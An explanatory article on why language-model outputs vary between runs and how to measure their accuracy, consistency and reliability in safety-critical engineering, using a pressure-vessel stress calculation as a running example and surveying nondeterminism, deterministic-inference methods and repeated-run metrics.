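# Reliability and consistency of language-model outputs in safety-critical science and engineering

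## What relying on a language model means in safety-critical work

A language model is a program that produces text or code by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Scientists and engineers use them to write simulations, calculate loads, list hazards, propose designs and analyse experiments. Some of that work is safety-critical, meaning that an unnoticed mistake can kill or injure people, damage the environment or cause a major loss. Relying on a model in such work means using its output in place of work a qualified person would otherwise have done. The risk depends as much on who checks the output before anyone acts on it as on how often it is wrong and how bad the mistakes are.

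### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* says a token in its Claude models is about 3.5 English characters long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, until it predicts that text well. In post-training, they reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a computer's check, such as correct answers to maths problems. Training produces a set of weights that makes some continuations more probable than others, rather than a table of correct answers.

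To answer a question, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A page takes several hundred draws. Each draw depends on the text so far, so an early choice of formula or unit can affect the rest of the answer.

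The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the top scores. The software divides each score by the temperature, raises the constant *e* to the power of each result, and scales the resulting values so that they add up to 1. *GenAI and GraphRAG*, teaching material from the software company Neo4j, gives an example with three candidate words. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, consistent with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The leading word's probability rises to 86.7% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 50.6% at temperature 2. Because the order of the words never changes, a low temperature makes answers more alike but not more correct. If the wrong formula has the highest score, the software selects it nearly every time at a low temperature.

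Anthropic warns its users that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Answers can still vary because of the arithmetic and the way the servers run. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, notes that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

Many current models also generate a long "chain of thought" before the final answer. This helps on hard problems, but the reasoning can be unsound even when the answer is right. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count that as a failure in itself.

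All of this describes a single response to a question. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. Given a beam to analyse, an agent might write a program, run it, read the error message, correct the code and run it again before submitting a result. The loop helps with mistakes that show up when the code runs but does little about other mistakes. It also adds new sources of error, since the agent chooses which files to read, which tools to call and when to stop.

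### The work at issue

Simulation code offers a fairly clean test of reliability. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method that divides a body into many small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics across them. One task was to write a function that computes how a thin plate bends under load. The best model produced correct code in 87.1% of single attempts, with no chance to run the code first. The incorrect code can be hard to notice because, as the paper points out, a program can run and return believable numbers while computing the wrong thing.

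Published success rates for generated code do not always measure correctness, which is a much higher standard than running without errors. In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026), the most basic score records only whether the code imports and runs on a dummy input.

Even in a short engineering calculation, a language model that uses the wrong formula can make an unsafe design pass its check. In a thin-walled cylindrical pressure vessel, the stress around the wall equals the pressure times the radius divided by the wall thickness. At a pressure of 2 megapascals (MPa), a vessel with a radius of 500 mm and a 10 mm wall has a stress of 100 MPa around the wall and half that along its length. If the steel may carry at most 80 MPa, the vessel should fail, but a model that uses the lengthwise formula would calculate 50 MPa and wrongly pass it.

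Hazard analysis is the work of identifying what could go wrong before anything does. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a chemical plant section by section and asks, for example, what would happen if the cooling water stopped or flowed backwards. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts ask similar questions about control actions, such as when it would be dangerous to open a valve or leave it shut. Researchers are already trying language models on such work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) concerns STPA by language models, and *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) concerns safety knowledge for medical devices. The main danger in this work is often a missing row in a table, which is harder to spot than a wrong number.

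A design proposal can meet every stated requirement and still be unsafe. A model might propose a lighter bracket for an aircraft seat that holds the static load specified in the request but cracks under vibration, which the request didn't include. Failures in research data analysis can be harder to notice. An agent cleaning data from a drug trial might delete the records of every patient with incomplete data. If some of those patients left because of side effects, the drug will look safer than it is, and the final chart will look normal.

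### Suggestion, draft and unchecked result

How much a language model's errors matter depends on how people use its output. If they treat it as a suggestion, an expert does the work independently and at most compares the result with the model's answer. If they treat it as a draft, an expert reads and corrects it but does not redo the work. They may also use the output without further checks, perhaps because software passes it straight to the next step.

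With the same model, the number of errors that get through depends on how engineers check its work. Suppose a model gets 13 of 100 stress calculations wrong, roughly the failure rate of the best model in the single-attempt tests by Hamdi and colleagues. If an engineer redoes all 100, the errors show up as disagreements and take some time to resolve. A wrong figure gets through only if the engineer makes the same mistake or defers to the model. If the engineer reviews the calculations as drafts and finds 10 of the 13 errors, three get through. If nobody checks, all 13 do.

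The reviewer's ten out of thirteen is an invented figure, and real reviewers may do better or worse. The errors they miss are unlikely to be a random sample, because a reviewer is more likely to notice a stress of 50,000 MPa than one of 50 MPa that should be 100.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between tools that assist a person and tools that act alone. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. This assumes that the person reviews the output, which may not always happen. Someone with forty pages to sign may skim them, and a draft is then used unchecked even though no one decided to skip the review. Pan and colleagues cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained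 nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI, that were not removed in any review it received.

Reliance can also vary within one job. For example, an engineer might recompute the final stress but use the model's table of loads without checking it.

### Accuracy, consistency and reliability

A run is one complete attempt at a task. Accuracy is the share of runs whose result is correct. Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task give the same result, right or wrong. Three imaginary tools show how accuracy and consistency can differ for the pressure vessel, where the correct stress is 100 MPa.

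| Tool | Stress in five runs (MPa) | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0% | Complete |
| B | 100, 100, 50, 100, 100 | 80% | Partial |
| C | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100% | Complete |

Tool A always gives the same wrong stress, so an engineer who reran it as a check would be falsely reassured. Tool B is right far more often, and anyone who runs it several times can notice a problem when one answer differs from the rest. Someone who runs it only once has a one-in-five chance of getting the wrong answer, 50, with no sign that it is wrong.

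Consistency is still useful, particularly once people know where a tool fails. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks with one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. The first is much easier to manage because its users can learn which tasks not to give it, while the second could fail on any task.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs a stated function correctly, under stated conditions, over repeated use. Tool C's perfect record over five runs on one vessel does not establish its reliability, because it is little evidence of how the tool would perform on other vessels or when the same request is worded differently.

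Rabanser and colleagues explain that the classical engineering definition of reliability assumes a clear account of what counts as a failure, a known pattern of demands on the system and a bounded set of operating conditions. They think all three are ill-defined for today's agents. For instance, an agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list in advance every web page or instruction it will meet. The researchers therefore offer measurable stand-ins and don't claim to provide a full reliability figure.

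Pan and colleagues are more willing to use the established methods now, provided that engineers define failure, set the limits of use and document the evidence for the exact configuration in service. Engineers would then need to retest whatever a change of model, prompt or tool affects. Pan and colleagues would also count a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the question to a person. Much of this disagreement probably stems from differences between tasks. An engineer can write down the permitted inputs and the correct answer for the stress in a thin-walled cylinder, but it is hard even to say what a complete answer to an open-ended hazard study would contain.

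### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a result meets its specification, for example that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks that the specification fits the real world and the intended use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the development of AI systems similarly, pairing validation with defining a system's purpose and verification with assessing whether it works as specified.

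In the vessel example, a colleague who repeats the calculation by hand and gets 100 MPa has verified it. Validation means checking whether 2 MPa is the right pressure and whether the thin-wall formula suits this vessel. If a pump fault can raise the pressure to 3 MPa, the worst-case stress is 150 MPa, and the verified figure is falsely reassuring. The formula is also inaccurate near an opening in the wall, where stress concentrates.

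Pan and colleagues give an example from maintenance in which an assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. No single component appears to have failed. The resulting action would be wrong, but a check that the technician had followed the procedure correctly would still pass.

### Severity

An error rate does not measure severity, which is how bad the consequences of an error are. If a tool returns 50 MPa for the vessel, the engineer approves a wall that is too thin. If a tool returns 200 MPa, the engineer specifies more steel than the job needs. Two tools that each make one of these errors once in a hundred runs are equally accurate, but the first tool's errors endanger people near the vessel, while the second's waste money.

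Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary file-management agents that are both 80% accurate, one of which occasionally misnames a folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents. To capture the difference, they use a standard formula in which risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They keep this safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still average well. Aviation and nuclear regulators similarly set the tightest limits on the failures with the worst consequences.

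Most benchmarks mark each answer only as pass or fail, so a score of 87.1% does not show whether the errors in the other 12.9% would have wasted a few hours or caused a roof to collapse.

### What models can do in late 2026

The chatbots of 2023, with their invented facts and poor arithmetic, are no longer a good guide to what language models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for the evaluation organisation METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time, which is a very low success rate for safety-critical work.

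Progress is also less even on tasks whose answers no program can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding which hazards to include in a study is arguably closer to designing an evaluation than to writing code that a test can check.

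Benchmark results may also overstate how well models perform in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with data from inside two AI companies, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. These ratios depend heavily on how one matches benchmark tasks to office tasks, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

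The most direct evidence on reliability comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. Accuracy rose markedly across those releases, but their overall measure of reliability improved only slightly, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. The tasks were general research assistance and airline customer service, so the size of the effect may not carry over to engineering.

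## Why the same question can get different answers

The imaginary Tool B calculated the pressure vessel's stress correctly in four runs and gave half the correct value in the fifth. Real tools vary in this way for several reasons, and a setting that removes one cause usually leaves the others. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes by where they enter: the sampling of each token, the arithmetic on the server, the text placed in the prompt, and the tools an agent uses.

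### Random sampling

To draw a token at random, the software divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a random number in the range and selects the token whose interval contains it. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, a draw of 0.45 selects the third, whose interval runs from 0.30 to 0.60.

The random numbers used to sample tokens come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that uses a starting value, called the seed, to produce a series that looks random but is fixed by that seed. The same seed and the same probabilities therefore give the same tokens, so anyone who controls the software can repeat the sampling.

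Users of a hosted model often can't control the settings that affect randomness in its answers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patients' details from medical notes, reports that Amazon's Bedrock service offered no seed setting and rejected the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.8. The paper attributes all the variation between its runs to the servers. For Opus 4.8, that conclusion seems premature, because ordinary random sampling was probably still on.

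### Rounding

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and let *a* = 100, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.4.

- (*a* + *b*) + *c*: 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again.
- *a* + (*b* + *c*): 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

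BF16, a number format common in language models, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, although chips usually carry running sums at higher precision before rounding. A token's score is the result of a very large number of such sums.

A chip that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same total every time, so rounding makes answers vary only when something changes the order.

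### Other people's requests

A provider's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, because graphics chips (GPUs) work most efficiently that way. The programs that run on the chip, called kernels, can split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel. The software picks the fastest split for the current batch. It may cut a sum into many pieces when traffic is light, to keep the whole chip busy, and leave the sum whole when traffic is heavy. The same question sent at noon and at midnight can therefore get slightly different scores.

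Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab set out this explanation in September 2025 on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*. They argued that the kernels used to run language models mostly avoid the cause usually blamed until then, parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order. They also argued that processing the same batch twice gives the same bits, but the user can't repeat the batch. Nowrin adds, in a university presentation of the work titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that the problem also affects ordinary processors.

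Server load alone can change a model's final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems changed.

In many large models, the same disturbance can also affect how tokens are routed. A mixture-of-experts model has a router that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Hydari and Iqbal explain that this routing isn't inherently random, and the same input in the same batch can go to the same experts every time. But on a live service, routing can interact with the make-up of the batch and the server's load balancing. A token close to the boundary between two experts might then go to a different one, which would presumably change its scores by more than a rounding error.

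### How one token changes the rest

Most of these disturbances have no visible effect. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran questions 50 times alongside other requests on four small open models and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of those probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

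Rounding matters most when two or more tokens each have a substantial probability of being chosen. With two candidate tokens whose scores are *z*₁ and *z*₂, the probability of the first at temperature 1 is *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)). If rounding shifts the gap between the scores by a small δ, the probability changes by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. A shift of 0.04 therefore changes the probability by about 0.01 when *p* is 0.5, but by only about 0.0004 when *p* is 0.99.

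*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny change in the arithmetic reverses the order. The same could happen in the vessel calculation. Suppose the model has written "the pressure times the radius, divided by", and the two most probable next tokens are "t", which gives the correct formula, and "2", which begins the lengthwise formula's "2t". If "2" becomes slightly more probable and is chosen, every later token follows from that choice, and the model may apply the wrong formula without an arithmetic mistake and report 50 MPa.

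Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent the same question from getting different answers. The temperature formula would require division by zero, so the software simply picks the token with the highest score. This removes the random draw, but the scores still contain rounding errors. When the top scores are nearly tied, those errors determine which token is picked.

To show the effect, He's team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. According to Nowrin, they got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. *Batch-Invariant Kernels* reports that at the 103rd token, 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Both birthplaces are correct. The 992 runs must have diverged again later, since no text appeared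 more than 78 times.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, saw the same pattern in 350 requests to a small Llama model. They ran each request alone, then again on a busy server. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after that they seldom matched for more than a token or so at a time.

### Tools and model updates

When a language model acts as an agent, a different token can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal compare a database query for records marked "active" with one for records marked "active" or "pending". The queries differ by a few characters, but they return different data, and everything the agent does next depends on that data.

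An agent that sends the same query to a tool twice can get different results if someone has edited the database or web page in between. A timeout can also make the agent use a fallback. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent either of these, so to repeat such a run, engineers have to record what each tool returned and feed those results back to the agent.

Providers also change their models. Joshi and colleagues note that a company may release a new version under the same name, and that OpenAI warns customers of small differences over time. OpenAI has offered a seed and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps users spot changes to OpenAI's systems, but promised only "mostly consistent" results. An update is probably the more serious problem for safety-critical work, because it can change the error rate, and tests of the old version may no longer apply.

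A model can also appear more consistent than it is when the service running it doesn't fully apply the chosen settings. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, accessed through one such service, took identical actions in over 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7. The service didn't fully apply the temperature unless a second sampling setting was also changed. After that change, repeated runs of the same question gave about three different sequences of actions on average.

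### Making the output identical

He's remedy is batch-invariant computation, in which each kernel adds a request's numbers in the same order however many other requests share the batch. Three operations need changing because they involve long sums. For normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the model, each row of data stays on one part of the chip. For matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the work the same way for every batch size, which makes it about 20% slower. Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, is harder because the text arrives in stages. Its kernel cuts the text into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, a text of 6,000 tokens always splits into 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904.

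With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, but the work took longer. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports a separate timing test in which a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with these kernels, or 42 with a better attention kernel.

SGLang's developers built on He's kernels within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a test in which the ordinary mode gave as many as 18 different outputs in 50 trials and the deterministic mode gave one. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, which makes answers sampled above temperature zero repeatable.

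Gond and colleagues objected that making output repeatable this way slows every request on the server, including those that don't need it. When one of eleven requests needed repeatable output, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all eleven, cutting the total from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens the usual fast way, then checks them by recomputing them in fixed-size blocks, which keeps the order of addition in the check the same. It keeps the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it uses the token from the check, discards the later tokens and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and in the worst test the system had to regenerate 11% of the tokens.

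Two later systems keep the fast kernels and control the conditions under which they run. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the kernels always run on inputs of the same shape. Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, holds constant the few batch-dependent values that determine which kernel runs.

| Approach | What stays fixed | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| He's kernels, per *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* | Order of addition in every kernel | 42 seconds, against 26 normally |
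| SGLang's deterministic mode, per LMSYS | Order of addition in every kernel | 34% slower on average with two of three attention kernels |
| LLM-42, per Gond and colleagues | Order of addition in the check | 911 tokens a second, against 931 normally, with one request in eleven repeatable |
| *CoRun* | Shape of the batch | 15–324% more output than batch-invariant serving |
| Detent, per Xin and colleagues | Values that select the kernel | 1.04–1.17 times the normal time per token |

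The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models, chips and workloads differ. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, a much larger slowdown than the 34% that LMSYS reported on a smaller model. Still, the trend towards smaller slowdowns is clear enough. In 2025 repeatable output slowed servers enough that LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and by late 2026 the slowdown could be a few per cent on a well-tuned server.

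A system labelled "deterministic" may not be deterministic with every model, so the label needs checking against the model in use. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared token scores bit for bit while varying the batch, how the prompt was divided and whether stored results were reused. Three of four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang matched every time with a Llama model, but all four showed mismatches in every category of test with Google's Gemma3-4B. A difference in the last bit of a score may not change the answer, but it means the guarantee doesn't always hold. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the models its developers have validated. Qin and colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 of their comparisons and comes with a machine-checked proof, though it runs more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

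### How much answers vary in practice

The best-known measurements are now mainly of historical interest. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each test ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs of the same test.

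Answers to individual questions were less stable than the total scores suggest. On college mathematics, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half the questions, and it never produced the same text all ten times. Its median score was 69%, but it would have scored 88% counting only its best answer to each question and 44% counting only its worst. For Mixtral-8x7B, those best and worst scores were 75% and 3%. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, and its answers were the least repeatable on seven of the eight tests when the prompt included worked examples. This is consistent with the expert-routing explanation but doesn't prove it. When the team ran a small Llama model on its own machines without the usual speed optimisations, the output didn't vary.

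Tests published in 2026 suggest that newer models vary less, at least on short tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* ran agents five times on each of 20 questions at temperature zero and counted the distinct sequences of actions they took per question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.0, meaning they took the same actions every time, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 and the older Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), three Claude 4.5 models each wrote the same piece of code 50 times under three prompt layouts and produced between 3 and 21 distinct versions. The versions differed in details such as variable names, spacing and comments, which didn't affect whether the requested code was there.

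These tests are small and cover models from 2025 or earlier, and small differences can grow larger over long reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, with random sampling switched off, changing the number and type of GPUs and the batch size shifted a small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Results at temperature zero also don't apply to recent Claude models that accept only a temperature of 1.0, because users can't switch sampling off.

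### What identical output is good for

Bit-identical output is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent reports too low a stress for a vessel, and investigators suspect that it misread a unit in the input file. If they can replay the run exactly, they can correct the unit, run it again and attribute any difference to that change. Without exact replay, a different result might be due to chance, and they would need many runs of each version to find out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a replay also requires the original prompt, settings and tool results, so someone must have saved them. If investigators only need to know what the model wrote, a saved copy of the output is enough and takes almost no storage.

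When a model's outputs repeat exactly, auditors can confirm that an output came from the stated model by running the model again and comparing. Software teams can also see whether a change to a prompt or a tool has altered the results.

Determinism does not make an answer correct. Qin and colleagues say their definition of determinism does not cover correctness, and a model that always picks the lengthwise formula would satisfy it. Determinism also does not keep answers stable when the question is reworded, because the new wording is a new input with its own near-ties.

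Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic output should not be the norm, though they accept it for debugging and regression testing. They think a model's knowledge lies in the whole spread of answers it might give, and that a single fixed answer hides both the model's abilities and its rare, dangerous failures. In their experiments, models kept more of their accuracy on reworded questions when the researchers sampled ten answers and took the most common one than when they used a single answer at temperature zero. An unspecified Claude model kept 85–91% of its original accuracy with ten samples, compared with 79–82% with the single answer.

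This comparison is weaker than it looks. It compares a vote among ten answers with a single answer, so some of the gain may come from the voting, and most of the models are old. The concern about hidden failures is still sound, and it matters for safety-critical work because an engineer who sees one fixed answer cannot tell if the model was nearly evenly split between two formulas.

But the argument is mainly against relying on a single answer, and a team can have repeatable output without doing that. With seeded sampling, such as SGLang offers, a team could run a hazard study under ten different seeds and compare the ten lists of hazards. If an investigator asked for any one of those lists a year later, the team could reproduce it exactly, provided it had kept the same model and software.

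## How consistency across repeated runs is measured

Engineers can't predict how much a model's answers to their own question will vary, because too many things can change them. They have to run the task repeatedly and compare the results. However, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers on agents report only a first-attempt success rate, too often from a single run.

A sound measurement goes through these steps:

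1. Fix the task and the configuration. The configuration covers the exact model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the input files, the tools and the scaffold, which is the program that connects a model to its tools.
2. Run the task *n* times, each time from a clean start, and keep every result.
3. Decide what counts as the same result, preferably before looking at any.
4. Calculate a score for each task, then average the scores across tasks.
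5. Report the uncertainty, along with the number of runs and tasks.

Each run needs a clean start because the usual formulas assume that runs are independent. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, notes that its scores predict fresh attempts only if the runs are independent and the configuration stays the same. If an agent can read notes left by its previous run, ten runs may provide little more information than one. Evaluators also need a rule for scoring crashes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested agents on business tasks, counted server errors as failures. That makes sense for a user who needs an answer, but it mixes the model's mistakes with outages, so it helps to record the two separately.

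### Pass or fail

When a grader can mark each run right or wrong, researchers mostly use two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and Pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, Pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and Pass^k equals *p*^*k*.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers estimate both measures from *n* runs, of which *s* succeeded. The standard estimators look at every possible group of *k* runs among the *n*:

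- Pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- Pass^k = C(*s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, and it is zero when *k* is larger than *n*.

Suppose a model calculates a pressure vessel's stress correctly in three of five runs. There are ten ways to choose three runs from the five. Pass@3 is the share of these groups with at least one success, which is 100% because only two runs failed. Pass^3 is the share in which all three runs succeed, which is 10% because only one group qualifies. Pass@k suits work where a reliable check can identify a correct result, such as code with a thorough set of tests. Pass^k is more relevant to an engineer who will use the tool many times and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

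A simpler method puts the observed success rate straight into the formula, which here gives 0.6³, or 21.6%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this overestimates Pass^*k* on average. If the true success rate is 60%, the true Pass^3 is 21.6%, but over many five-run tests the simpler method averages about 30%, while counting groups averages exactly 21.6%. However, counting groups gives zero for every task with fewer than *k* successes, so it can't show which of those tasks are harder. *One Success Isn't Reliability* used the simpler method for that reason, with 20 runs per task.

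Five runs give very rough estimates of both the success rate and Pass^k. For three successes in five, a standard 95% interval for the success rate runs from 23% to 88%. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the Pass^k estimate. With a true success rate of 60%, their formula gives a standard error of about 28 percentage points for Pass^3. They also warn that the estimated error drops to zero when every run succeeds, although this doesn't prove that the tool will always succeed. A tool that is right 80% of the time would pass five runs in a row about one time in three.

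Pass@k and Pass^k both mix consistency with accuracy. To measure consistency separately, Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. It equals 1 when all the runs succeed or all fail, and 0 when half succeed and half fail.

| Successes in five runs | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 0.36 |
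| 2 | 90% | 0% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 100% | 10% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 100% | 40% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task the model always fails, just as it is for a task it always gets right, so the score is only useful alongside accuracy. For example, on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. The score also overstates the consistency of erratic tools when there are few runs. A tool that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it would average 0.2 in five-run tests because some sets of five come out lopsided by chance.

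Across many tasks, Pass^k shows whether a model's failures are spread evenly or fall on the same tasks each time. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs per task for 11 recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single runs and passed all eight on 44% of tasks. If it had a 69% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight on only about 5% of them, so it must solve some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were almost equal on single runs, at 29% and 28%, but Gemini passed all eight on 18% of tasks and Kimi on 0%, so a user could learn which tasks to trust to Gemini but would find none for Kimi.

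### Numbers

Marking numerical answers right or wrong discards information about how far apart they are. Reporting their average and standard deviation, a measure of spread, keeps some of that information but can mislead. Suppose four runs agree closely on the vessel's stress, giving 100.0, 100.4, 99.8 and 100.1 MPa, while a fifth uses the wrong formula and gives 50.0 MPa. The average is 90 MPa and the standard deviation is 22 MPa, which wrongly suggests that the answers are scattered around 90 MPa.

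A more informative method is to set a tolerance, say 2%, and count the pairs of runs that agree within it. Here six of the ten pairs agree, and the report can list the outlier separately. The tolerance should depend on the decision the number will inform. If the steel's allowable stress is 80 MPa, the four similar answers all lead to rejecting the vessel. If it is 100.2 MPa, three of them lead to accepting the vessel and one to rejecting it, even though the four differ by less than 1%.

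*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on designing physical devices, mainly ones that guide or filter light. A design passes if it obeys the physical constraints and reaches at least 95% of every performance target. The best agents passed five of 26 tasks. The team also ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the whole set three times. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.316, with a standard deviation of 0.011 between runs. But its scores on several individual tasks varied considerably, and it failed others all three times, so the steady average would be little help to an engineer who needs one of those devices.

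In data analysis, results can differ between runs because the model analysed the data differently each time. tairc's newsletter article *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo* summarises an experiment in which Cui and Alexander had six models carry out the same analysis 480 times, with ten runs for each combination of model, prompt and temperature. Identical settings sometimes led to different conclusions, even at temperature zero. Cui and Alexander traced the differences to choices such as which files to exclude and how to treat missing data. They used one dataset and one question, so such differences may be more or less frequent in other analyses. Comparisons of repeated analyses should cover these choices as well as the final figures.

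### Designs and text

Comparing designs or documents word for word doesn't work. "Cooling water stops" and "loss of coolant flow" describe the same hazard, while "valve fails open" and "valve fails closed" differ by one word and mean opposite things. One alternative is to compare structure by breaking each output into elements, such as hazards, parts or connections, and counting the matches. If one run lists ten hazards, another lists eight, and six appear in both, the overlap, called the F1 score, is 2 × 6 / (10 + 8), or 67%. Another is to compare meaning by checking whether each output does what it should, which usually requires an expert with a checklist.

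In *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, Iftikhar and Rausch (2026) had three models generate 540 class diagrams, which show a program's parts and the relationships between them, for a hospital billing system and a network of weather sensors. Each model worked from three wordings of each request, with three prompting methods and ten runs of every combination. The researchers compared the diagrams with an expert's reference design and calculated a stability index, 1 / (1 + *v*), where *v* is the variance between wordings plus the variance between runs.

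GPT-4o mini scored a perfect 1 for stability with all three prompting methods, but its hospital designs contained none of the required relationships with the standard prompt and 43% with the best method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 1 with two of the methods but repeatedly left out relationships, such as the link between a component and the interchangeable rules it was meant to use. Gemini 2.5 Flash's designs kept roughly the same meaning from run to run, but the number of classes and the connections between them changed.

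The stability index is hard to interpret. Gemini's designs varied a lot, but its index was about 0.91. If the index uses scores between 0 and 1, like the paper's other measures, even the most erratic model would get more than 0.6. The models are also old, so newer ones may omit less. But the stable omissions matter for hazard studies, because comparing ten lists won't reveal a hazard that the model left out of all of them.

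### The Princeton study of agent reliability

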